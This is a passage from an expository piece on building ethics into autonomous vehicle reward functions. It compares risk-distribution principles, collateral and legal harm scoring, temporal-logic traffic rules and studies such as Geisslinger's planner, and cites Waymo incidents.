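Steering out has the lowest total because it endangers almost nobody except the cyclist. Holding the lane spreads the risk most evenly. Braking hard has the highest total, and the passenger bears most of it, but nobody on that path faces a harm above 0.2.

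Each principle has a familiar weakness. The Bayes principle permits a heavy burden on one person if the others gain enough. The maximin principle would rule out holding the lane even if the cyclist's chance of being hit were one in a million. Because a bell-shaped probability distribution never reaches zero, a designer applying maximin has to choose a probability below which a possible victim is ignored.

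The equality principle can be satisfied by making people worse off. Suppose that, on the path that steers out, the risk to the passenger and the pedestrian rose from 0.001 to 0.010, the cyclist's level. Nobody would benefit, but the average gap would fall from 0.006 to zero. The average risk would rise from 0.004 to 0.010. With equal weights, the two changes cancel exactly, so the combined score for these two terms is the same whether the planner endangers one person or all three.

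Equal weights also don't give the terms equal influence. If γ is 1, the maximin term is roughly a hundred times larger than the others, so it alone determines the choice, and the planner brakes. If γ is 12, the weighted totals are 0.0102 for steering out, 0.0082 for holding the lane and 0.0100 for braking, so the planner holds its lane.

Averaging also makes one person's safety count for less against a quick and smooth ride when the street is busy. In ordinary driving, the planner adds the risk cost to the costs of discomfort and lost time. A pedestrian with a risk of 0.010 adds 0.010 to the average when alone on the street but only 0.001 when nine other people are in view. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users so that crowded scenes don't distort the balance between the principles.

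### What the planner did in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. Some reproduce recorded traffic, and others are handmade to be dangerous. The team compared three versions: an ethical one that weights the principles equally, a selfish one that minimises risk to the car itself, and a standard one that ignores risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic does not react to the car.

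Most risks were close to zero under all three versions, so the comparison uses the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both versions that consider risk reduced it for everybody. Compared with the selfish version, the ethical one left the car's own risk about the same and lowered the risk to others, most of all to pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced higher risks than anyone else because a collision hurts them more.

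The collision results support this less well, because cumulative harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish versions. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The benefit to pedestrians and cyclists therefore appears mainly in the risk estimates that the planner was designed to minimise, which are weaker evidence than fewer injuries would be.

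The code is public, and running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor, according to the project's code page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) introduces a variant of the planner and compares it with the original in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. The variant adds a penalty when total risk exceeds a reference value and uses a modified prediction network.

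| | Original planner | Wei and Wang's variant |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to all other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Vulnerable road users among them | 3.11 | 3.45 |

The variant cut total harm by 19 per cent but increased harm to vulnerable road users by 11 per cent. Wei and Wang suggest that the heavy weight on overall risk may be responsible. That would fit the invented table, in which the lowest total leaves the cyclist most exposed. However, they also changed the prediction network, so the cause remains uncertain. The original planner also failed to complete nearly three in ten scenarios, so it is far from ready for the road.

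### The motorcyclist with a helmet

Measuring severity accurately can lead a car to hit the person who took more care to stay safe. Evans and colleagues discuss a case from the engineer Noah Goodall in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the severity is 0.3 with the helmet and 0.5 without, a car that minimizes harm would hit the helmeted rider. Riders who learned of this would have a reason not to wear helmets.

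Hitting the helmeted rider gives the lower total harm, the smaller gap in harm between the two riders and the lower maximum harm, so changing the weights on the three principles does not change the choice. Aiming at the bareheaded rider instead does more harm and looks like a punishment for not wearing a helmet.

Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to ignore helmets, even though they plainly affect injuries. The Geisslinger planner already does so, because its harm model distinguishes only protected from unprotected road users. If a car that ignores helmets hits each rider equally often, the average severity is 0.4 instead of 0.3. A designer who chooses this approach accepts somewhat worse injuries, in the rare cases where the choice arises, in order to treat riders fairly and preserve the incentive to wear a helmet.

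### Claims of different strength

The planner's first two principles combine risks across everyone in the scene. Evans and colleagues propose a different approach, Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user has a claim on the vehicle not to be harmed. The worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much importance society attaches to protecting that kind of person. A moral profile specifies how the vehicle weighs its passengers against the people outside.

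The method does not add up claims across people, so many small injuries cannot outweigh one grave injury by number alone, as they could if it minimised total harm. It also has a narrower scope than the Geisslinger planner, because it applies only when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger somebody else or break traffic law. A separate model handles ordinary driving.

The valences are the most contentious part. In their example, Evans and colleagues rank young pedestrians first and adult vehicle passengers last, and order everyone else by age and type of road user. They acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions by age, and they present their settings as a "what if" study, not a recommendation.

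They tested two profiles, risk-averse altruism and threshold egoism. Risk-averse altruism protects the road user with the highest valence unless the passengers face a severe injury. Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless somebody with a higher valence faces a severe injury. In the simulated dilemma, a car with three occupants can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. Harm is the change in speed multiplied by a constant for physical vulnerability. Each manoeuvre has an 80 per cent chance of going as planned, or 90 per cent at the edge of the range. Otherwise, the car ends up in a neighbouring position.

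| Initial speed | Car hits | Speed difference (m/s) | Expected harm to its passengers | Expected harm to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Oncoming car | 23.1 | 7.02 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 14.1 | 2.46 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 14.2 | 12.64 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Oncoming car | 14.87 | 4.08 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.63 | 1.12 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 6.07 | 4.86 | 0.56 |

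At 15 metres per second, the altruistic profile hits the pedestrian and the egoistic profile hits the wall. At 7.5 metres per second, they swap. The choices depend on the thresholds for severe injury, which are 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal vehicle collision. At the higher speed, hitting the wall would severely injure the passengers, so the altruistic profile protects them instead. Hitting the pedestrian would also cause severe injury, so the egoistic profile sacrifices its passengers. At the lower speed, neither injury counts as severe, so each profile follows its basic preference.

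The label "altruistic" is therefore a poor guide to whom the car will hit. The thresholds also make the choice abrupt. Near a threshold, an error of a few tenths of a metre per second in the predicted impact speed would make the altruistic car hit the child instead of the wall, just when its estimates are least reliable.

### Three theories, one pedestrian

*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) compares three rules for combining harm to different people. In a simulator, two pedestrians step into the road, the car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them, and an oncoming vehicle suddenly appears there. The utilitarian rule picks the action with the lowest sum of expected harm. The contractarian rule starts from the action that spreads harm most evenly, then reduces the largest harm as long as nobody else's increases. The egalitarian rule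 weights expected harm by its variance, so it penalises both large and uneven harms.

All three chose the same sharp steering and differed only in speed. Each run ended with the car hitting a pedestrian.

| Rule | Speed command | Harm to own car | First pedestrian | Oncoming car | Second pedestrian | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | brake | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 | 3.1 |
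| Contractarian | hold | 0.383 | 4.38 | 0.730 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| Egalitarian | accelerate | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 4.5 |

Under the egalitarian rule, the vehicle sped up and was expected to hit both pedestrians. Total harm was the highest in the table and was less evenly spread than under the utilitarian rule (the standard deviation across the four parties was 2.07, compared with 1.56). However, the three runs list different harms for the same combination of braking and steering, so the rules were not applied to identical options. De Moura and colleagues accept that the egalitarian rule had worse consequences here and suggest that a measure other than variance might work better.

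The result also depends on the vulnerability constant, which De Moura and colleagues set to 1 for everyone before applying any moral theory, because the fatality curves they used show no clear difference at such low speeds. The same change of speed therefore counts as the same harm to a pedestrian as to a car occupant. The alternatives listed under the contractarian rule would have hit the oncoming car and spared both pedestrians, but they spread the harm less evenly, with a standard deviation of at least 2.81, against 1.83 for the chosen action. If the pedestrians' constant were 1.5, with everything else unchanged, the chosen action's standard deviation would rise to 2.87, and the rule would start from one of the actions that spare the pedestrians.

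## Collateral harm: bystanders, animals, property and other traffic

In the simulation by de Moura and colleagues, the oncoming vehicle was in no danger until the autonomous car crossed into its lane to avoid two pedestrians. All three of their rules ignore this and count harm to the oncoming vehicle just as they count harm to the pedestrians who stepped into the road. Many people would object that the oncoming driver had no part in the emergency, and a separate score for collateral harm is one way to build that objection into a reward function.

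### A narrow sense and a wide one

In the narrow sense, harm is collateral if it results from the vehicle's attempt to avoid some other harm and affects someone or something that would have been safe had the vehicle kept to its course.

The wide sense drops both conditions and covers any loss to anyone or anything except the vehicle and whatever it was about to hit. Suppose a car fails to brake, hits a van and pushes the van into a cyclist. The cyclist's injury is collateral only in the wide sense, because the car made no evasive maneuver.

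| Case | Narrow sense | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|
| The car swerves onto the pavement to miss a child and hits a pedestrian | Yes | Yes |
| The car brakes so hard for a child that the following car crashes into it | Depends on the baseline | Yes |
| The car steers onto the verge to miss a stationary car and hits a dog | Yes, if animals count | Yes, if animals count |
| The car scrapes a parked car to avoid a cyclist | Yes, if property counts | Yes, if property counts |

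Whether the crash in the braking case is collateral depends on what "kept to its course" means. If it means holding the same speed, the following driver would have been safe, and the crash is collateral. If it means staying in lane and braking, as most people would expect a driver to do, the car did keep to its course and diverted no harm, so the crash is not collateral. Designers need to choose this baseline before scoring, or two of them will score the same rear-end crash differently.

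If the dog is instead standing in the lane and the car hits it rather than swerve into oncoming traffic, neither sense of collateral harm covers its death, because the dog was what the car was about to hit. A designer who wants the death to count needs a penalty for harming animals as well as one for collateral harm.

Scraping the parked car is collateral in both senses, and hardly anyone would think it wrong. Calling a harm collateral describes how it came about, not how serious it is. A designer who wants to give collateral harm extra weight can use a fixed penalty or a multiplier. A fixed penalty, such as the −1 for collateral harm in the Pradhan scheme, would add as much for a scratched door as for an injured pedestrian if the designer extended it to property. A multiplier scales with the damage, so doubling the penalty for a scratch still leaves a small penalty.

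### The case for extra weight

The argument for counting diverted harm more heavily has three premises:

1. The pedestrian on the pavement was safe and would have stayed safe if the car had not swerved.
2. By swerving, the car causes that pedestrian's injury. By staying in lane, it would only have allowed the child's injury.
3. Causing an injury is worse than allowing an equally severe one.

It follows that injuring the pedestrian should lose more points than injuring the child equally badly.

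The first premise can be tested by rerunning the scene in a simulator without the swerve. The third is a moral claim that many deontologists accept and utilitarians reject. It doesn't specify how much worse causing an injury is, so it justifies some extra weight but not a particular amount.

The second premise is the weakest when the agent is a car. In the usual trolley problem, the person at the switch did not set the trolley in motion and can walk away from it. A car's software controls the object that is about to hit the child. *Parameterized Decision-making with Multi-modal Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving system that chooses every tenth of a second between moving left, moving right and following the lane. Each option, including following the lane, comes with its own steering angle and its own accelerator or brake setting, so none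 of them amounts to doing nothing.

The difficulty extends beyond emergencies. A car passing a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave, and leaving more room brings it closer to oncoming traffic. Krügel and Uhl (2022) study choices of this kind, in which every option carries some risk and no outcome is certain. Participants' preferences differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. If a car distributes risk all the time, it is hard to say that it merely allowed any particular distribution.

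### Predictability and reliance on lanes

One reply is that staying in lane can deserve special treatment even if it is not a form of inaction. Other road users can anticipate and react to a car that brakes in its lane more easily than one that may swerve in any direction.

Another reply is that people rely on cars to stay in their lanes. Pedestrians walk on the pavement because they expect cars to stay off it, and a cyclist in the opposite lane has chosen that position expecting cars not to cross into it. A car that swerves into either of them defeats a precaution they have already taken.

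Both replies replace the claim that the car merely allows the harm ahead with other reasons, and those reasons would produce different weights. A deer on the verge does not rely on lane markings, so reliance is no reason to add weight to hitting it. People also have less to rely on in a car park or on a shared street without lanes. Reliance can even favour the person ahead, since a pedestrian on a marked crossing expects cars to stop, just as a pedestrian on the pavement expects them to keep off. The two pedestrians' claims may then cancel out, leaving only predictability as a reason to stay in lane.

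### What people prefer when the risks are uncertain

Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, tested attitudes to staying in lane in two experiments with 1,638 participants in total. In the first, an autonomous vehicle could hit another road user whether it stayed in its lane or swerved. According to Pradhan and colleagues, the vehicle made an emergency stop in both cases. Participants always knew the probability of hitting the pedestrian ahead, but they knew the probability of hitting the bystander only in some versions.

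Participants' preferences and moral judgements varied considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, but the judgements varied less when a probability was unknown. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying in lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected loss.

In the second experiment, people judged the vehicle after it had hit someone. The outcome affected their judgements of swerving more than their judgements of staying in lane. This matters to a company that will have to defend its cars after a crash, but it is evidence about blame and does not show that one injury is worse than another.

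A multiplier on diverted harm can express part of this preference. Suppose staying in lane carries a 50 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, swerving carries a 30 per cent chance of hitting the bystander, and the injuries would be equally severe. A car that minimises expected harm swerves, but it stays in its lane if diverted harm counts more than 1.67 times as much as other harm. If the risk to the bystander is 5 per cent, the multiplier has to exceed 10 to keep the car in its lane.

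The probabilities influenced participants' judgments, which fits a finite multiplier better than an absolute ban on swerving, although the averages could hide a group of participants who would never swerve. The results for unknown probabilities are harder to reproduce in a reward function, because the designer must first supply an estimate to multiply. The designer could, for example, assume that somebody may be standing wherever the sensors cannot see.

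*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by utilitarianism*, a virtual driving study from 2019, points the other way. Participants had to choose which obstacles to crash into, including human-like figures of different ages and in groups of different sizes. Some scenes tested whether participants treated the pavement as a protected space. They generally spared the larger number, and the other variables had limited influence. The results may differ from those of Meder and colleagues because the virtual drivers chose between visible victims in an unavoidable crash, whereas Meder and colleagues left it open whether anyone would be hit. Real cars usually face that uncertainty, so the experiments by Meder and colleagues are the better guide for a designer, but they do not show that the preference holds when swerving would clearly save several people.

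### A penalty for making the follower brake

Some reward functions already include a term for the effects of a manoeuvre on other traffic. Xia and colleagues penalise their car when the vehicle directly behind it slows down:

$$r_4 = \frac{v_{t+1} - v_t}{2\,a\,\Delta t} \quad \text{if } v_t - v_{t+1} > 0.1 \text{ m/s, otherwise } 0$$

Here v is the follower's speed, a is a reference acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and Δt is the time step of 0.1 seconds. The term has a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.9 for safety, 0.8 for efficiency and 0.6 for comfort.

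If the follower brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared, it loses 0.5 metres per second in one step, so the term is −0.83, or −0.17 after weighting. The efficiency term includes the car's speed as a fraction of the speed limit, so driving faster by a fifth of the limit adds 0.16 per step, which almost offsets the penalty for the follower's braking.

Xia and colleagues trained and tested the system in CARLA, with and without this term.

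| | With the term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time per kilometre (s) | 53.61 | 53.33 |
| Time during which the follower was slowing (s) | 5.48 | 6.67 |
| Follower's delay index | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| Shortest time to collision (s) | 3.15 | 2.23 |

The delay index divides the follower's actual travel time by its travel time on a free road. With half a per cent more driving time, the car spent 18 per cent less time affecting the follower and kept a larger safety margin for itself. The results are averages from one simulator and measure disturbance to traffic, so they don't show how many rear-end crashes the reward term would prevent.

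The formula captures collateral harm only roughly. It covers only one following vehicle, so if a second follower runs into the first, the term measures only how much the first one slowed. It also does not account for the reason for braking, so the car can lose points when both vehicles slow down for a red light, even though it has imposed nothing on the driver behind. If the follower hits the car, a separate collision penalty of 20 applies, or 18 after weighting. This penalty is the same whether the collision dents a bumper or breaks someone's neck.

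### Heavy neighbours and light ones

*Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) adjusts risk for the mass of surrounding vehicles. For each of up to six neighbours, its formula calculates a risk that rises with the neighbour's mass and speed and falls with its distance. A correction factor keeps the risk from growing in full proportion to mass. The reward function subtracts the sum of these risks, so the car receives a higher reward for keeping away from lorries.

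They compared this measure with time to collision on a simulated three-lane motorway where about a quarter of the vehicles were heavy. In dense traffic, this measure reduced the average number of conflicts (close encounters that crossed a safety threshold) from 4.34 to 0.66. Conflicts with heavy vehicles fell from 2.67 to 0.33, and average speed rose from 19.9 to 22.4 metres per second. Neither version caused a collision, so these results also concern risk, not injuries.

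The formula from Chen and colleagues measures the danger that neighbouring vehicles pose to the car. At equal speeds and distances, it assigns more risk to a lorry than to a motorcycle, which gives the car a reason to choose a gap beside the motorcycle. Ranking the neighbours by the harm they would suffer should roughly reverse that order, because in the injury model that Geisslinger and colleagues use, the lighter party undergoes the larger change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 15,000 kg lorry, the lorry's velocity changes by about 9 per cent of the closing speed. If it hits a motorcycle that weighs 300 kg with its rider, the motorcycle's velocity changes by about 83 per cent.

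Their collision penalty does not correct for this, because it is a flat 100 whatever the car hits. A designer who cares about both effects needs two terms, one for danger to the car's occupants and one for danger to everyone else.

### Parked cars and animals

Property damage needs its own term in the reward function because a single penalty for all collisions can lead a car to risk hitting a person to avoid minor damage. Suppose a car can steer left, with a 10 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist, or right, where it is certain to scrape a parked car. If every collision loses 50 points, the expected penalty is 5 points for steering left and 50 for steering right, so the car steers left. If the scrape loses only 1 point, the car steers right.

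The NAVSIM score already makes a limited distinction of this kind. Repair costs provide a natural way to set the size of a property damage term, but comparing that damage with an injury then requires putting a price on the injury.

Harm to animals is harder to weigh. Knox and colleagues suggest a reward component for harm to humans and animals together, but they do not build it, and a designer would still have to decide how much a cat counts compared with a child. According to Paulo and colleagues, the Moral Machine sorts people's choices into nine categories, one of which is how often they save humans rather than pets. Participants generally preferred to save humans. This preference gives an order of priority when a car must hit one or the other, but it does not determine how hard a car should brake for a cat when there is traffic behind it.

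The Pradhan scheme gives the animal itself no weight, so an agent following only the scheme's justice column would have no reason to stop for a dog in its path.

### The cat on 16th Street

In the last week of October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi killed a cat named KitKat in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo confirmed the death that Thursday, according to the local news site Mission Local (2025). The company said the vehicle had stopped to pick up passengers, and the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Waymo expressed sympathy to the owner and promised a donation to an animal rights organisation. It did not respond to the site's request to review the video.

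According to a complaint made to the city the next day, the cat was on the pavement when the taxi pulled up to the kerb (The Star, *San Francisco mourns cat killed by Waymo self-driving car*, 2025). The two accounts are compatible because they describe different moments.

Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, responded with a resolution urging state leaders to let counties vote on driverless cars. Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025) quotes her complaint that corporations "make choices that impact our neighborhoods without our consent". An earlier state bill would have let cities regulate such vehicles, but lawmakers withdrew it after a committee tried to rewrite it, according to KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor Calls for Robotaxi Reform After Waymo Kills Neighborhood Cat* (2025). Industry experts who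 spoke to Mission Local (2025) thought separate county rules would be unwieldy, but agreed that Waymo had to do better to regain the community's trust. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that another Waymo vehicle later hit a small unleashed dog.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, added the cat's death to its public record of AI incidents after video of the death came out in December. Its entry, *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), attributes the death to a failure to detect the cat under the vehicle. This is the OECD's interpretation, not the finding of an official investigation.

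None of these accounts describes how Waymo's software weighs harm to animals, so the case provides no evidence about its reward or cost function. If the software did not detect the cat, no penalty for harming animals could have changed its decision to pull away. The case does show the limits of "collateral harm" as a label. In Waymo's account, the taxi was pulling away from the kerb and was not avoiding anything, so it diverted no danger onto the cat. A reward function that counted only diverted harm would therefore assign no penalty for the death.

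### Leaving a harm out

A zero of that kind makes the learner indifferent to the outcome. Knox and colleagues list missing attributes among the warning signs in a reward function, citing earlier work by Amodei and others for the point that omitting an attribute "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. In their example, a car rewarded for progress but not for its passengers' experience may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

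The learner seeks the highest total reward, so even a tiny gain can lead it to cause harm that carries no penalty. If a reward function has no penalty for scraping a parked car, and squeezing past it saves enough time to earn 0.1 points, scraping the car will score higher every time. A designer who thinks property matters very little should therefore give it a very small weight rather than leave it out.

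No designer can list everything that a car might damage. Knox and colleagues mention a proposal, also from Amodei and others, to penalise the policy's impact on its environment in general. They warn that such a penalty may share the problems of reward shaping, which rewards behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of rewarding good outcomes. Thirteen of the 19 publications they reviewed use reward shaping. One of them penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

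A general penalty can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the car loses 1 point for every road user whose speed it changes. A child is waiting at a crossing, and three other cars are behind the car. Stopping makes all three slow down and loses at least 3 points, while driving past loses none because the child keeps waiting.

The designer also has to choose a baseline for the car's effects. If the baseline is a street where the car never appeared, every journey has an impact, and a large enough penalty would keep the car parked. If the baseline is a car that holds its lane and speed, braking for the child counts as an impact and running the child over does not, unless the measure also includes what happens to the child. Penalising only harmful effects would avoid this result, but the designer would again have to list which effects are harmful.

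## Legal harm: lawful victims, broken rules and liability

Designers can take much of their list of harmful conduct from traffic law, which forbids speeding, running red lights and passing a stopped school bus. However, work on driving software uses "legal harm" to mean three different things. Pradhan and colleagues mean harm to a person who was acting lawfully. Others mean a breach of traffic law by the vehicle, or liability, the duty to pay for the outcome.

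### One child, three scores

Suppose a child runs across a residential street against a red pedestrian signal. An autonomous car is approaching at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), where the limit is 8. The child appears 15 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to react, brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and hits the child at about 9 metres per second. At the speed limit, it would have stopped within 9 metres.

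Suppose a speeding autonomous car injures a child who is crossing on red. A score for lawful victims would not count the injury, because the child was crossing illegally. The speeding would count towards a score for rule breaches even if the child had stayed on the pavement. The company would probably be liable, since the car would have narrowly missed the child at the speed limit, although a court might reduce the damages because the child crossed on red.

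Small changes to the scene move the three scores independently:

| Case | Harm to a lawful person | Rule breach by the car | Liability for the car's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child crosses on red, car is speeding | No | Yes | Likely |
| Child crosses on red after a ball rolls out, car keeps to the limit but does not slow | No | No, unless careless driving counts | Possible |
| Child crosses on green, a lorry shunts the stationary car into the crossing | Yes | No | Unlikely |
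| Car speeds along an empty street | No | Yes | None |

A single weight on "legal harm" would treat these cases alike or miss some of them, depending on what the programmer meant by the term.

### Do people who keep the rules have a stronger claim?

Pradhan and colleagues give extra protection to people who cross lawfully because doing so fits the norms of a rational society. A fuller version of the argument has four premises:

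1. People who keep the rules accept a cost, such as waiting at a red light, and rely on others to do the same.
2. A person who breaks a rule creates a danger that he or she could have avoided.
3. If a danger has to fall on somebody, it is fairer for it to fall on whoever created it.
4. The vehicle can tell who that is.

If all four hold, injuring the lawful person should lose more points than injuring the unlawful one equally badly.

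Many people prefer to spare those who have kept the rules, even when they can choose to treat both sides equally. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a survey by Bigman and Gray that offered this choice. The share of participants who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent, but 53.1 per cent still preferred to spare those who had kept the rules. The survey had fewer than 1,000 participants and doesn't show whether their preferences are right.

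The third premise has a problem of proportion. A pedestrian who crosses on red in Germany normally faces a 5-euro fine. In the Pradhan scheme, hitting that pedestrian straight ahead loses one point instead of two, so killing two such people counts the same as killing one lawful person. A defender can reply that nobody is being punished, since the car will hit somebody whatever it does.

That reply works only when every option hits somebody, but a reward function also operates in ordinary driving. Suppose slowing down loses 0.03 points of progress and removes a 2 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian. If the pedestrian is acting lawfully, slowing avoids 0.04 points of expected penalty, so the car slows. If the pedestrian is acting unlawfully, slowing avoids only 0.02 points, so the car keeps its speed. Only one person is at risk, so fairness between possible victims cannot justify taking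 that risk to save time.

The second premise fails for anyone who could not have been expected to comply. Young children and people with dementia break rules they do not understand. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly and one who is running for his life. A designer could exempt children, but the software would have to estimate age, and Hölzer notes that current systems cannot do this reliably. Small figures are also harder for sensors to detect.

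Judging lawfulness is also hard, which weakens the fourth premise. Pedestrian signals face the pedestrian, so the car may not see them, and someone who set off on green may still be in the road after the light changes. Suppose one in ten people in the road is crossing unlawfully, and the car judges lawfulness correctly nine times out of ten. Out of 100 people, it would flag 9 of the 10 unlawful crossers and 9 of the 90 lawful ones as unlawful, so half of the people who lose protection would be crossing lawfully.

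The first premise would depend on local law even if the sensors were perfect. Great Britain has no general offence of jaywalking. California's Freedom to Walk Act, in force since 2023, stops police from ticketing pedestrians for crossing unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. New York City legalised crossing against the signal through a measure its council passed in 2024. When the law changed, a car that weighted its penalties by legal status would have doubled its penalty for hitting such a pedestrian, although the act and the danger were the same.

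A person waiting on the pavement should not have to bear a danger that somebody else created, and a designer can respect that without reducing anyone's protection. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, proposes braking as the default in a crash. He expects most dilemmas on the road to arise from unlawful behaviour, and he finds it ethically questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger. A car that brakes in its lane spares the bystander and still brakes as hard as it can for a child in its path. The proposal helps less when both people are in the car's lane and braking cannot save them.

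### The responsibility principle

The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues applies a version of the same argument to risk. It assigns each road user i a responsibility value r<sub>i</sub>, from 0 up to but not including 1, and adds up

$$J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

where R<sub>i</sub> is that person's risk. The planner then subtracts J<sub>R</sub> from the risk cost, using the same weight as the Bayes term for total risk. A value of 0.5 should halve the person's contribution to that term. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude the value 1 because the Bayes term would then disregard the person completely. The equality and maximin terms keep their full size.

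A road user can bear responsibility for breaking a traffic rule, for driving a motor vehicle, or for having had room to avoid the collision, as the following driver usually has in a rear-end crash. Driving a motor vehicle carries a small responsibility value that depends on the vehicle's mass, however well it is driven, because heavy and fast vehicles create most of the danger in traffic. Breaking a rule reduces protection for the child in the road, while driving a motor vehicle reduces it for the motorists around the child.

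To detect rule-breaking, the planner computes a reachable set for each road user, which is the area the person could physically and legally reach over time. If a predicted collision lies inside that area, the person is not responsible for it under the traffic rules. If it lies outside, the collision is either physically impossible or would require the person to break a rule.

A child standing at the kerb on a red signal has broken no rule, but the street lies outside the child's legally reachable set. The planner therefore discounts the risk that the child will run out, even though careful drivers slow down near children because of that risk.

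The formula also needs a correction. The Bayes term is an average over the n road users, but the responsibility sum, as printed, is a plain total, so the net weight on a person's risk is 1/n − r<sub>i</sub>. With four road users in view and a responsibility of 0.5, it is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and these two terms reward the planner for *increasing* that person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues state that the shared weight is there to prevent this. Dividing the responsibility sum by n as well makes the net weight 0.125, which is positive, as they intended.

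Geisslinger and colleagues also hope that the principle will discourage pedestrians from stepping out and relying on an autonomous car to stop. It could only deter pedestrians who know about the discount and believe in it, so it would not deter a child chasing a ball. They did not test the principle, and they leave the size of the discount for each violation to future research.

### Turning a traffic rule into a number

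Scoring the vehicle's own breaches avoids judging other people, but it requires a way to measure how serious those breaches are. A fixed penalty for speeding gives a learner that is already 6 metres per second over the limit no reason to slow down to 1 over. Engineers often write traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. One variant, signal temporal logic, also measures how far the car is from breaking a rule, or how badly it has broken it.

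For a speed limit, the rule and its score are

$$\varphi = \Box\,(v \le v_{max}), \qquad \rho = \min_t\,(v_{max} - v_t)$$

The box means "at every moment", v is the car's speed, and ρ (rho) is the smallest margin along the drive. The car that hit the child has a ρ of −6. A car that never exceeds 7 metres per second on the same street has a ρ of +1.

Longer rules follow from a few conventions. "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, "A or B" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Eventually" takes the highest score over time, where "always" takes the lowest. The American rule for school buses needs the word "until", written here as U:

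$$\Box\,(\text{bus signalling} \rightarrow (\text{car stopped}\;\,U\;\,\text{signals off}))$$

A car that stops for the bus but sets off again while the lights are still flashing breaks this rule, though it would satisfy one that only required it to stop at some point.

The designer has to make further decisions to turn ρ into a reward. A reward that rises with every positive margin rewards the car for driving very slowly, so the designer should score only the negative part. The minimum also ignores duration, so one second at 6 m/s over the limit scores the same as a minute. Adding up the excess over time distinguishes them, giving 6 for the second and 360 for the minute. Speeding breaches are measured in metres per second and lane breaches in metres, so before combining them the designer has to decide how many metres of lane breach equal one metre per second of speeding.

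Some rules are hard to encode in a reward function because they depend on words such as "careful" or "reasonable". People use shared practice to interpret these words. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) points out that a machine has only the interpretation its programmers gave it.

### Crossing a solid line to pass a van

A van is parked in the car's lane, beside a solid centre line. The car can wait, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the line by one metre and leave more room. The figures below are invented, and risk is again probability times severity.

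| Option | Risk to a pedestrian beside the van | Risk from oncoming traffic | Total | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Squeeze past | 2% × 0.05 = 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0010 | None |
| Cross the line | 0.2% × 0.05 = 0.0001 | 0.1% × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 1 metre |

Waiting is safest, but the van may stay all afternoon, and any reward for progress will eventually make the car move. It can then cross the line or squeeze past the van, and crossing the line carries a fifth of the risk. If the designer deducts more than 0.0008 per metre of encroachment, the car will squeeze past instead, so the stricter penalty for breaking the rule makes the street more dangerous.

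Lawmakers often write exceptions into traffic rules. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. In temporal logic, an "or" joins the rule to its exception, so at every moment the car must be either on its own side of the line or passing a stationary vehicle with enough clear road ahead. If the manoeuvre needs 60 metres of clear road and the car's sensors detect 90, the exception applies and there is no penalty. If they detect only 40, the exception fails, and the formula uses the higher of the two scores, which is the one for being one metre over the line.

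No list of exceptions will cover every street, though. A finite penalty lets the car cross the line in a case nobody wrote down, such as a fallen tree, if the designer sets the penalty low enough for the safety gain to outweigh it.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

A recall of Waymo's robotaxis gives designers a reason to score rule breaches as well as expected harm, even though the solid-line calculation might seem to support scoring expected harm alone.

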